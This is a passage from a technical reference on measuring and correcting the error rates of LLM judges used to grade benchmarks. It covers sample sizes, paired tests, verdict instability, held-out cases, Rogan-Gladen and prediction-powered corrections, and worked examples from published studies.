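Suppose a grader makes no mistakes on n independent cases. If its true error rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one for which this probability is 5%:

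(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and therefore p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

A grader that makes no errors on 100 cases could therefore still have an error rate of up to about 3%, and a grader that makes none on 20 cases could have an error rate of up to about 14%.

The same reasoning gives the number of cases needed to show that an error rate is below a chosen limit. If the tester allows k mistakes, n must be large enough that a grader with an error rate exactly at the limit would make k or fewer mistakes at most 5% of the time. The binomial distribution gives these minimum numbers:

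| Mistakes allowed | Limit 10% | Limit 5% | Limit 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 4 | 89 | 181 | 913 |

These numbers apply separately to each group that has its own limit. Showing that false acceptances are below 5% for E+C′ and also for E′+C′ takes at least 59 cases of each.

The smallest test is rarely the best, because it also fails many good graders. A grader with a true error rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of judging 59 cases without a mistake, but a 96% chance of passing a test of 181 cases that allows up to four mistakes. If the true error rate is 5%, each test wrongly passes the grader at most 5% of the time.

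If the aim is to estimate a rate rather than show that it is below a limit, halving the margin of error takes about four times as many cases. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, such as ten cases of each label, and then collecting more of whichever label contributes more to the uncertainty. When estimating J, the gain from an unequal split can be small. If sensitivity is 0.94 and specificity 0.70, the best split of 200 cases is about one to two, but it shortens the interval by only 5% compared with an equal split. An unequal split would also leave some cases without a matched control.

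### Comparing each case with its control

The 22-point effect of the explanation on wrong code compares two versions of the same 100 submissions. The tester can therefore look at the two verdicts in each pair as well as the two totals. Here is one invented set of verdicts consistent with the totals above:

| | Accepted with faulty explanation | Rejected with faulty explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted with sound explanation** | 7 | 23 |
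| **Rejected with sound explanation** | 1 | 69 |

Only the 24 pairs with different verdicts contribute to the explanation's effect, which is (23 − 1)/100 = 22 points. If b and c are the numbers of pairs that changed in each direction and n is the total number of pairs, the standard error of the effect is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, or 4.4 points. The 95% interval runs from about 13 to 31 points. Getting the same precision from two unrelated sets would require about 148 cases in each.

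The directions of the changes are also evidence that the explanation affected the verdicts. If it had no effect, a pair with different verdicts would be equally likely to differ in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 23 to 1 would occur about three times in a million.

Pairing helps because some programs are harder to judge than others, whatever the explanation, and this difficulty cancels out within a pair. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes the same point about comparing two models on the same questions. By its formula, if the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

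The pairs also show how often the judge recognizes a seeded fault. It accepted 94 of the E+C submissions and rejected 70 of the E+C′ submissions, so it got both verdicts right in between 64 and 70 pairs. Finding the exact number requires the individual verdicts.

### Judges that change their verdicts

A judge may give different verdicts on the same submission. Setting its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero doesn't fully prevent this. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times on identical inputs at temperature zero. On one benchmark, the rate at which verdicts flipped ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5–10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 4.9% overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at all.

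*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar pattern at a temperature of 1. Two small GPT models flipped about 14% of their verdicts on average. Their verdicts never changed on many questions but split almost evenly on others. The unstable questions were mostly about coding, writing and reasoning. Both studies asked judges to choose between two answers, so the rates may differ for judges that accept or reject a single submission.

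Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. They reveal how much a judge varies, but they don't replace more cases. Suppose that, of the 100 submissions like E+C′, the judge always accepts 25, always rejects 65 and accepts the other 10 half of the time. Its average acceptance rate is 30%, and the margin of error depends on how the tester counts:

| Design | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| One run per case | ±9.0 points |
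| Three runs, averaged within each case | ±8.6 points |
| Three runs, wrongly treated as 300 cases | ±5.2 points |
| Unlimited runs, averaged within each case | ±8.4 points |

Extra runs on the same cases reduce only the uncertainty caused by the judge's inconsistency. Most of the uncertainty comes from which 100 cases the tester happened to build. The test should also use the judge the same way the benchmark does. If the benchmark takes a majority vote of three runs, the test should count the majority verdict.

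A judge that gives the same verdict every time it repeats an evaluation can still be wrong. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B had the most consistent scores of the listed judges across repeated evaluations on MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions. But its verdict changed on 19% of items when the two answers swapped places, compared with 3.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Several variants of one problem

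Enlarging a set by making ten wrong versions of each program instead of one may add little information, because a judge that misunderstands the problem may misjudge all ten.

If each problem supplies m cases and verdicts on the same problem have correlation ρ, the variance of the estimated rate is roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent cases. With 10 problems, 10 variants of each and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the 100 cases give about as much information as 18 independent ones. The interval for 30 acceptances then widens from 0.22–0.40 to about 0.14–0.53.

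Miller measured this effect on real evaluations. In MGSM, which contains translations of the same math questions into several languages, the correct standard error was 1.9 times as large as the one calculated by treating every translation as a separate question. In a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times as large as the one calculated by treating every question as separate.

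A practical remedy is to resample whole problems. The tester draws problems at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many as the original set, keeping all the variants, controls and repeated runs of each problem drawn. The tester then recalculates the error rates. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The Python library *evalci* (2026) includes this method.

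Resampling doesn't help when the grader has made no mistakes, because every new sample will also contain none. It is also unreliable with only a few problems. In a test of 100 cases, one case from each of 100 problems is usually better than ten from each of ten, although several variants per problem help the tester find which faults a grader misses.

### MBABench-2.0: built examples and real attempts

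In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (October 2026), Poeltl, Yen and colleagues tested the judge for their benchmark, MBABench-2.0, on both constructed examples and real work. In the benchmark, agents build financial spreadsheets from scratch. The judge, an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol, checks 109 of the 129 quality criteria.

For each of these 109 criteria, the researchers made a clean spreadsheet that met the criterion. The task's author then altered it by hand so that it clearly violated the criterion, but in a way the judge could detect only by inspecting the file. This is the same design as a seeded fault with a matched control. The judge assessed every spreadsheet three times, giving 327 verdicts on clean spreadsheets and 327 on altered ones.

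The researchers also had experts grade 12 real attempts by four agents and compared 1,152 of the judge's verdicts with the experts' verdicts. They call a missed violation a "false negative", which is called a false acceptance here. The counts for the real attempts in this table follow from the published percentages.

| | Built examples | Real attempts |
|---|---|---|
| False rejections | 1 of 327 (0.3%) | 17 of 936 (1.8%) |
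| False acceptances | 11 of 327 (3.4%) | 24 of 216 (11.1%) |
| J | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The judge was more than three times as likely to miss a violation in real work as in the built examples. If the 216 verdicts were independent, the interval for the 11.1% would be 8% to 16%. The true uncertainty is greater because the verdicts come from only 12 spreadsheets, but the gap is probably real. Natural violations may be harder to recognize than built ones. The judge also had an easier task with the built examples because it checked one criterion at a time. For each real attempt, it worked through all the applicable criteria in a single conversation.

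The 12 mistakes on built examples involved 11 spreadsheets. Only one spreadsheet received the wrong verdict twice, so a majority vote would have been wrong on 1 of 218. Mistakes on real attempts may also vary between runs. When the judge graded 90 real attempts three times each, all three verdicts agreed for 90.0% of the criteria. Poeltl and colleagues calculate that 89.7% would agree if each run were independently correct 96.4% of the time, which was the judge's accuracy in the comparison with experts. If its mistakes are independent between runs, a majority vote would remove most of them.

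The overall rates are weak evidence of how well the judge handles any single criterion, because each criterion had only one violating example. Even if the three runs were independent, three correct verdicts would be compatible with the judge missing that kind of violation 63% of the time. The results show that the judge did well across the criteria as a whole, but not that it is reliable on each of them.

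Small error rates also add up when a submission must satisfy many criteria. With a false-rejection rate of 1.8% on each of 109 criteria and independent mistakes, a perfect spreadsheet would pass all of them only about 14% of the time. The benchmark therefore allows a few violations at each level of importance, which raises the chance to 94.6% but also lets some spreadsheets with real violations pass.

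### Setting the pass mark beforehand

A tester who sets the standard after seeing the results can always choose one that the grader meets. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem when certifying models by fixing the tolerated failure rate and the acceptable risk of a wrong certification in advance. They certify a model only if the data show that its failure rate is below that limit. Testers can apply the same procedure to graders.

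For the invented judge, the tester might require error rates below 10% both on sound explanations with wrong code and on faulty explanations with correct code. With 100 cases in each group, the binomial calculation allows at most four mistakes per group. The judge made 30 in the first group and 40 in the second, so it fails under the code-only rule. Separate limits matter because, under a pooled limit, good results on the easy groups could offset bad ones on the mismatched cases.

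To show that the explanation has at most a small effect, the tester should choose the largest acceptable effect, for example 5 percentage points, and require the whole confidence interval to lie between −5 and +5. A statistically nonsignificant result isn't enough, because a small experiment may have too few cases to detect an effect. If verdicts differ in 10% of pairs, this test takes at least 154 pairs, and more if the observed effect isn't zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such bounds to detect changes in model behavior, along with a null test that compares two samples from the same model. The equivalent null test for a judge is to submit the same cases twice and check that the method finds no effect.

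The plan should also state how many runs to use and how to count missing verdicts. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were in a format the software could not read. Leaving them out, counting them as rejections or asking again could each give a different error rate.

### Keeping some cases unseen

Testers usually improve a judge by reading its mistakes and changing its instructions. If they then measure its error rates on the same cases, the measured rates will be too low, because the new instructions may fit those particular cases. Similarly, Collot and colleagues say that choosing the acceptance cutoff for a grader that gives a score requires labeled data separate from the final test set.

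Poeltl and colleagues refined their judge after initial validation runs and added notes on criteria it had misapplied. If those runs used the same 218 examples as the final test, the 3.4% false acceptance rate probably understates the rate on new examples. The comparison with real attempts is more informative here.

The tester should divide the cases by problem before tuning begins, so that every variant and control of a problem is on the same side. Otherwise, if E+C′ is in the tuning set and E′+C is in the final test, a note about elements equal to x, added during tuning, would help with both. It is also worth keeping some types of fault, or all the faults written by one model, out of the tuning set, because real submissions will contain unfamiliar mistakes.

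The tester can use the unseen cases only once. If the judge fails and the tester reads its mistakes to improve the prompt, those cases become part of the tuning set, and the next version needs new ones. A tester who expects several rounds can divide the cases into more batches at the start, but each batch must be large enough for the limits. With a limit of 5% and four mistakes allowed, three rounds would need 543 cases in every group.

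## What the error rates say about a benchmark score

A benchmark score counts every submission that the grader accepts, including the wrong ones. If only the code counts and a share t of a model's programs is correct, the formula for the accepted share gives a reported score of

p = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t).

For the first grader in this reference, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, this gives the 66% counted there when 60% of the submissions are correct. Lee and colleagues use the same two rates to show that the direction of the error depends on how good the model is:

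| True share correct | 20% | 40% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 42% | 54% | 66% | 75% | 84% |

False acceptances raise the scores of weak models, which submit many wrong programs, while false rejections lower the scores of strong models, which submit mostly correct ones. The two kinds of error cancel out for a model whose true score is 75%. The measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by J, which is 0.6 here, so a 70-point difference shrinks to 42 points.

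### Correcting the score

Solving the formula for t gives

t = (p + specificity − 1) / J.

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the grader above, it converts 0.66 back to (0.66 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.60. If J is 0, the grader accepts the same share of correct and wrong programs, so no formula can recover t from p.

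A small J causes trouble too, because dividing by it magnifies every error in the numbers above it. Suppose the grader scores n submissions, and the tester estimated its sensitivity (Se) from m₁ correct programs and its specificity (Sp) from m₀ wrong ones. The variance of the corrected score is then approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + t² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / J².

The table gives the resulting margin of error for a model that is right half the time, assuming 1,000 scored submissions, 100 labeled programs of each kind, and equal sensitivity and specificity.

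| Sensitivity and specificity | J | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | ±4.8 points |
| 0.80 | 0.6 | ±10.6 points |
| 0.70 | 0.4 | ±17.7 points |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | ±37 points |

For comparison, labeling 200 random submissions from the model and counting the correct ones gives a margin of error of ±6.9 points. With a J of 0.6, the tester would get a better estimate from those labels alone than by using the grader.

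Scoring more submissions doesn't fully solve this. Even with an unlimited number, the correction has a smaller variance than counting the labels only if J is above about 0.71, again for a model that is right half the time and a grader with equal error rates. Lee and colleagues checked seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to have the smaller variance. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of general answers.

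The correction works well when its assumptions hold. In simulations with 1,000 scored and 200 labeled responses, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. The uncorrected intervals almost never did, except where the two kinds of mistake nearly canceled out. On real Chatbot Arena votes for six models, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95–99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

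In the Chatbot Arena test, the researchers estimated the judge's error rates from a random 10% of each model's own comparisons. The labeled answers therefore resembled those in the results being corrected, which is usually not true of constructed cases.

### Two equally good models

Suppose the invented judge from the previous section grades two models. Each writes correct code half the time and gives a sound explanation with 95% of its correct programs. Model A also gives a sound explanation with 40% of its wrong programs, while model B does so with 90%.

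| Submission | Judge accepts | Share of A's submissions | Share of B's submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| E+C | 94% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| E′+C | 60% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| E+C′ | 30% | 20% | 45% |
| E′+C′ | 8% | 30% | 5% |
| **Reported score** | | **54.6%** | **60.1%** |

Model B appears to lead by 5.5 points, though its programs work no more often than A's. The judge accepts more of B's wrong programs because they come with better explanations.

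The two models differ more than the real samples discussed earlier, in which 7% and 30% of failing programs had a sound explanation. If two equally good models differed by only that much, the false lead would be about 2.5 points, which could still change their order on a leaderboard.

Correcting model A's score with the error rates from the constructed cases moves it further from the true 50%. The pooled sensitivity was 0.77 and the pooled specificity 0.81, so the corrected score is (0.5455 − 0.19)/0.58, or 61.3%, compared with a raw score of 54.55%.

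The problem is the mix of cases. The tester built equal numbers of all four kinds, so half of the correct programs in the set have a faulty explanation, compared with 5% of A's. Weighting the judge's acceptance rates by A's real mix gives:

- sensitivity = 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.923
- specificity = 1 − (0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.08) = 0.832

With these rates, the correction gives exactly 50%. Model B has the same sensitivity but a specificity of only 0.722, so it needs its own correction.

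| Correction | Model A | Model B | B's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 60.1% | 5.5 points |
| Pooled rates from the constructed cases | 61.3% | 70.8% | 9.5 points |
| Model A's rates for both | 50.0% | 57.3% | 7.3 points |
| Each model's own rates | 50.0% | 50.0% | none |

Fiedler derives a formula for the error that comes from using the wrong rates. In the terms used here, it is

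[t × (true sensitivity − assumed sensitivity) − (1 − t) × (true specificity − assumed specificity)] / assumed J.

For model A and the pooled rates, this is (0.5 × 0.153 − 0.5 × 0.022)/0.58, or 11.3 points. Nearly all of it comes from the sensitivity, which measures how the judge treats correct code, even though the false lead comes from wrong code.

Constructed cases show that an explanation sways the judge, but the tester chose their proportions. The labeled set can have equal numbers of correct and wrong programs, because the Rogan-Gladen correction allows its share of correct programs to differ from the benchmark's. But the correction assumes that the correct programs in the labeled set resemble those in the benchmark, and likewise for the wrong programs. Correcting the scores therefore requires a labeled random sample of real submissions from each model.

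Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group's score and then combining the results. A tester could use the constructed cases to do this for submissions with sound and unsound explanations. Of model A's submissions, 67.5% have a sound explanation, and the judge accepts 75% of these. With that group's sensitivity of 0.94 and specificity of 0.70, the corrected figure is 70.4%. The corrected figure for the other submissions is 7.7%, and the weighted average is 50%. Nobody has to label the code, but someone has to assess the explanations in a random sample. The judge's error rates in each group must also be the same on real submissions as on constructed ones.

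### Spectrum effects

Medical researchers call the same problem a spectrum effect, in which a test's error rates depend on the patients in the study. A scan that detects large tumors more easily than small ones will have a higher sensitivity among hospital patients with advanced cancer than in a screening program. Its specificity will be higher if the people without cancer are healthy volunteers than if they have conditions that resemble cancer.

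For the invented judge, wrong programs with sound explanations are like the patients whose other conditions look like cancer. The more of them a set contains, the lower the judge's measured specificity.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, measured one automatic scorer on two different samples. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, and the scorer flagged responses that made unsupported claims about them. One sample deliberately included many difficult responses, and the other was balanced across models and prompts. The published counts give these rates:

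| Sample | Unsupported claims flagged | Other responses cleared | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 responses, many difficult | 66% | 86% | 0.52 |
| 288 responses, balanced | 97% | 89% | 0.86 |

Another language model supplied the reference labels, so the exact figures depend on its judgment. Still, the scorer looks mediocre on the first sample and good on the second. Neither value of J is a mistake, because each measures the scorer's performance on a particular mix of responses.

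A set of mismatched cases, like the difficult sample, is useful for finding failures but a poor basis for estimating how often they happen in ordinary submissions. It can overstate or understate that rate. The spreadsheet judge, for example, missed more violations in real work than in built examples.

### Using the labels more efficiently

If a labeled random sample is available, the Rogan-Gladen correction is often not the best use of it. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare it with prediction-powered inference, which starts from the labels and uses the grader only to adjust them:

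estimate = share correct in the labeled sample + λ × (share accepted among the other submissions − share accepted in the labeled sample).

Suppose 47% of 200 labeled programs are correct, and the grader accepts 51.5% of them but 54.5% of another 1,000. The labeled programs were probably a little weaker than the rest, so the estimate should be higher than 47%. The increase is λ times the 3-point difference in acceptance rates. For model A and the invented judge, the best λ is about 0.63, which gives an estimate of 48.9%. A less accurate grader gets a smaller λ, and a useless one gets 0, so the estimate then uses only the labels.

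For model A, with 200 labeled submissions and 1,000 others, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Raw score | ±3.1 points, around a value 4.6 points too high |
| Rogan-Gladen, with A's own rates | ±7.2 points |
| Counting the labels, without the grader | ±6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered, with the best λ | ±5.0 points |

The raw score has the smallest margin of error, but it is the only one with a systematic error. A narrow interval around a reported score can therefore be misleading if it reflects only the number of submissions.

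In simulations by Chen and colleagues, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the best prediction-powered ones when sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6. They also tested the methods on real Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and treating 10% of the votes as labels. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which made them almost useless, while the tuned prediction-powered intervals were 27 to 30 points wide.

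Even in the better result, the judges seem to have added nothing useful. Their J values were only 0.14 to 0.46. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 labels, but counting those labels alone would give an interval about 25 points wide.

Prediction-powered inference is also stricter than Rogan-Gladen in requiring the labeled submissions to be a random sample of those in the benchmark. Lee and colleagues show in a simulation that the method becomes biased if the labeled set has a different share of correct answers than the benchmark. Mixing constructed cases into the labeled sample would therefore make the estimate unreliable.

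### When corrections fail

The biology answers that Fiedler had Mistral Large judge provide a real case like that of the invented models A and B. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's lead over Qwen 2.5 7B, in percentage points, on those biology questions and on a set of math questions. It includes 95% intervals for the corrections that used labels from both models.

| | Biology | Math |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
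| Raw scores | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's rates for both | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, each model's own rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Prediction-powered, each model's own labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) |

Gemma was the better model in biology, but its raw score was well below the other model's, and applying the same correction to both made the error much worse. Subtracting one corrected score from the other cancels the specificity terms and leaves the raw difference divided by J. A shared correction can therefore enlarge a false lead, but it can't remove or reverse one unless J is negative.

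Separate corrections avoided the false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference got the direction right but exaggerated the difference, and its interval didn't contain the true value. None of the methods made up for the judge's low J of 0.09 for one of the models.

The judge saw each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. In biology, it accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. This may be because Gemma more often reached the right answer with reasoning that the judge considered wrong or incomplete, a mismatch similar to E′+C.

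The math results show that checking whether two models have "significantly" different error rates can mislead. The interval for the difference in J ran from −0.25 to +0.02, which includes zero, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when the two models were practically equal.

Crayton found a similar problem when comparing prompts instead of models. The scorer agreed with the reference labels on 92% of the balanced sample, but its false alarm rate ranged from 3% to 33% depending on the prompt. The samples were too small to establish that these rates really differed, so Crayton also checked the comparisons directly.

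In the scorer's labels, unsupported claims were 9.3 points more common after a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge than after a neutral request to reconsider. When the reference model relabeled the responses to both prompts for the same 300 model-question pairs, the difference shrank to 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero, so most of the apparent effect had come from the scorer.

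For another pair of prompts, Crayton tried the Rogan-Gladen correction, with separate error rates for each prompt. It reduced an apparent difference of 11.3 points to 3.2, while relabeling gave 7.0. The corrected interval was wide, from −14.6 to +19.7, because Crayton had only 48 labeled responses per prompt for estimating the error rates. Relabeling the responses in the comparison was more informative than correcting the scores with error rates from a small separate sample.

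A correction can also fail when the grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined the automatic quality check on an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch, the check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems. In a later batch of 100 conversations, it flagged none, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. A tester who corrected that result by assuming the check catches about a fifth of defective conversations would still estimate that all 100 were fine.

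The researchers slightly overstate the problem when they conclude that a check that flags nothing provides no basis for estimating the true defect rate. If the check caught a fifth of defective conversations, flagging none of 100 would suggest that at most about 15% were defective. But nobody knew whether the catch rate from the earlier batch still applied, and the human review suggests that it didn't.

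### Does passing the mismatched cases make a benchmark trustworthy?

Suppose a grader meets its error limits on a well-built set of mismatched cases. The conclusion that its benchmark scores can be trusted depends on four further premises:

1. The labels are right.
2. The cases cover the faults that occur in real submissions.
3. The grader treats constructed and real cases alike.
4. Its error rates are equal across the models being compared.

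A grader can pass by making the same mistakes as the labels, for example if both come from the same weak test suite. A careful tester guards against this by relying on stored failing inputs and brute-force comparisons instead.

That reply is strong for constructed code but weaker for explanations and real submissions, which often have no such proof. In Crayton's comparison of prompts, two language models gave different labels to 57 of 1,200 responses, or just under 5%. But changing seven of the 600 labels behind the 2.3-point difference would have erased it. With the second model's labels, the 7.0-point difference became 10.7, close to the scorer's original 11.3. Small labeling errors can therefore matter when the models' scores are close.

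**Coverage.** A set of one-character faults doesn't test whether the grader detects a missing feature or a program that is too slow. Suppose the set covers the types of fault found in 70% of a model's wrong programs, and the grader rejects 95% of those. If nothing is known about the other 30%, the grader's specificity could be between 0.665 and 0.965. With a sensitivity of 0.95, a model that is right half the time could score between 49% and 64%.

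The tester can narrow this range by collecting real wrong programs, sorting them by type of fault and adding cases for the missing types. This takes work, but finding the common types doesn't require a huge sample. The food-ordering agent shows why the work is worthwhile. Human reviewers found 30 recurring problems, and 15 of them belonged to categories that the judge's scoring form didn't cover, such as keeping track of the cart.

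Earlier evidence counts against assuming that error rates measured on constructed cases also hold for real ones. With GPT-4-turbo's J of 0.22 on natural Java submissions, a true difference of ten points appears as 2.2 points. A correction that assumes the J of 0.67 from seeded faults raises it only to 3.3 points.

The harm is sometimes smaller. In the spreadsheet benchmark, the experts judged that the real attempts met 81.3% of the criteria, and the judge's figure was 81.9%. Correcting that figure with the rates from the built examples gives 81.5%. If both kinds of mistake are rare, a transferred error rate can be quite wrong without changing the score much.

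Testers can answer this by labeling some real submissions and comparing the error rates. The test must also use the verdict that determines the benchmark score. In their study of the food-ordering agent, Zhang and colleagues found that the judge had noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. None of these conversations failed the quality check, because the software that produced the final verdict never used the judge's notes or scores. A tester who read only the notes would have thought the system was catching many of the defects.

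**Equal error rates.** Models A and B show how a grader can favor one model while following the same procedure for both. The tester can address this directly by estimating the error rates separately for each model, but that requires many wrong programs. With 100 from each model, the difference between the grader's specificity on A's programs (0.832) and on B's (0.722) would have a margin of error of about ±11 points, so the tester could easily miss the difference that creates B's false lead. A margin of ±5 points would take more than 500 wrong programs from each model.

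It is often more efficient to label both models' submissions on the same problems and check whether the lead remains, as Crayton did for prompts. If only the code counts, hiding the explanation from the judge takes even less work and removes this cause, though the models could still differ in coding style or in the faults in their code.

There is also a reply that doesn't require equal error rates. Suppose the other three premises hold, and the grader's error rate is at most e in every group, including the matched ones. Whatever mix of explanations a model produces, its reported score must lie between

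(1 − e) × t and (1 − e) × t + e.

The scores of two equally good models can therefore differ by at most e, aside from random variation. If e is 5%, a model that is right half the time would score between 47.5% and 52.5%. A reported lead clearly larger than five points would have to be at least partly real, but a smaller one could come entirely from the grader's errors.

This bound is the most useful result of limiting each group's error rate separately, because a pooled error rate doesn't guarantee it. The invented judge rejects 40% of correct code that has a faulty explanation, so e would have to be 0.40. Its exact acceptance rates give a tighter range, but two models that are each right half the time could still score up to 28 points apart.
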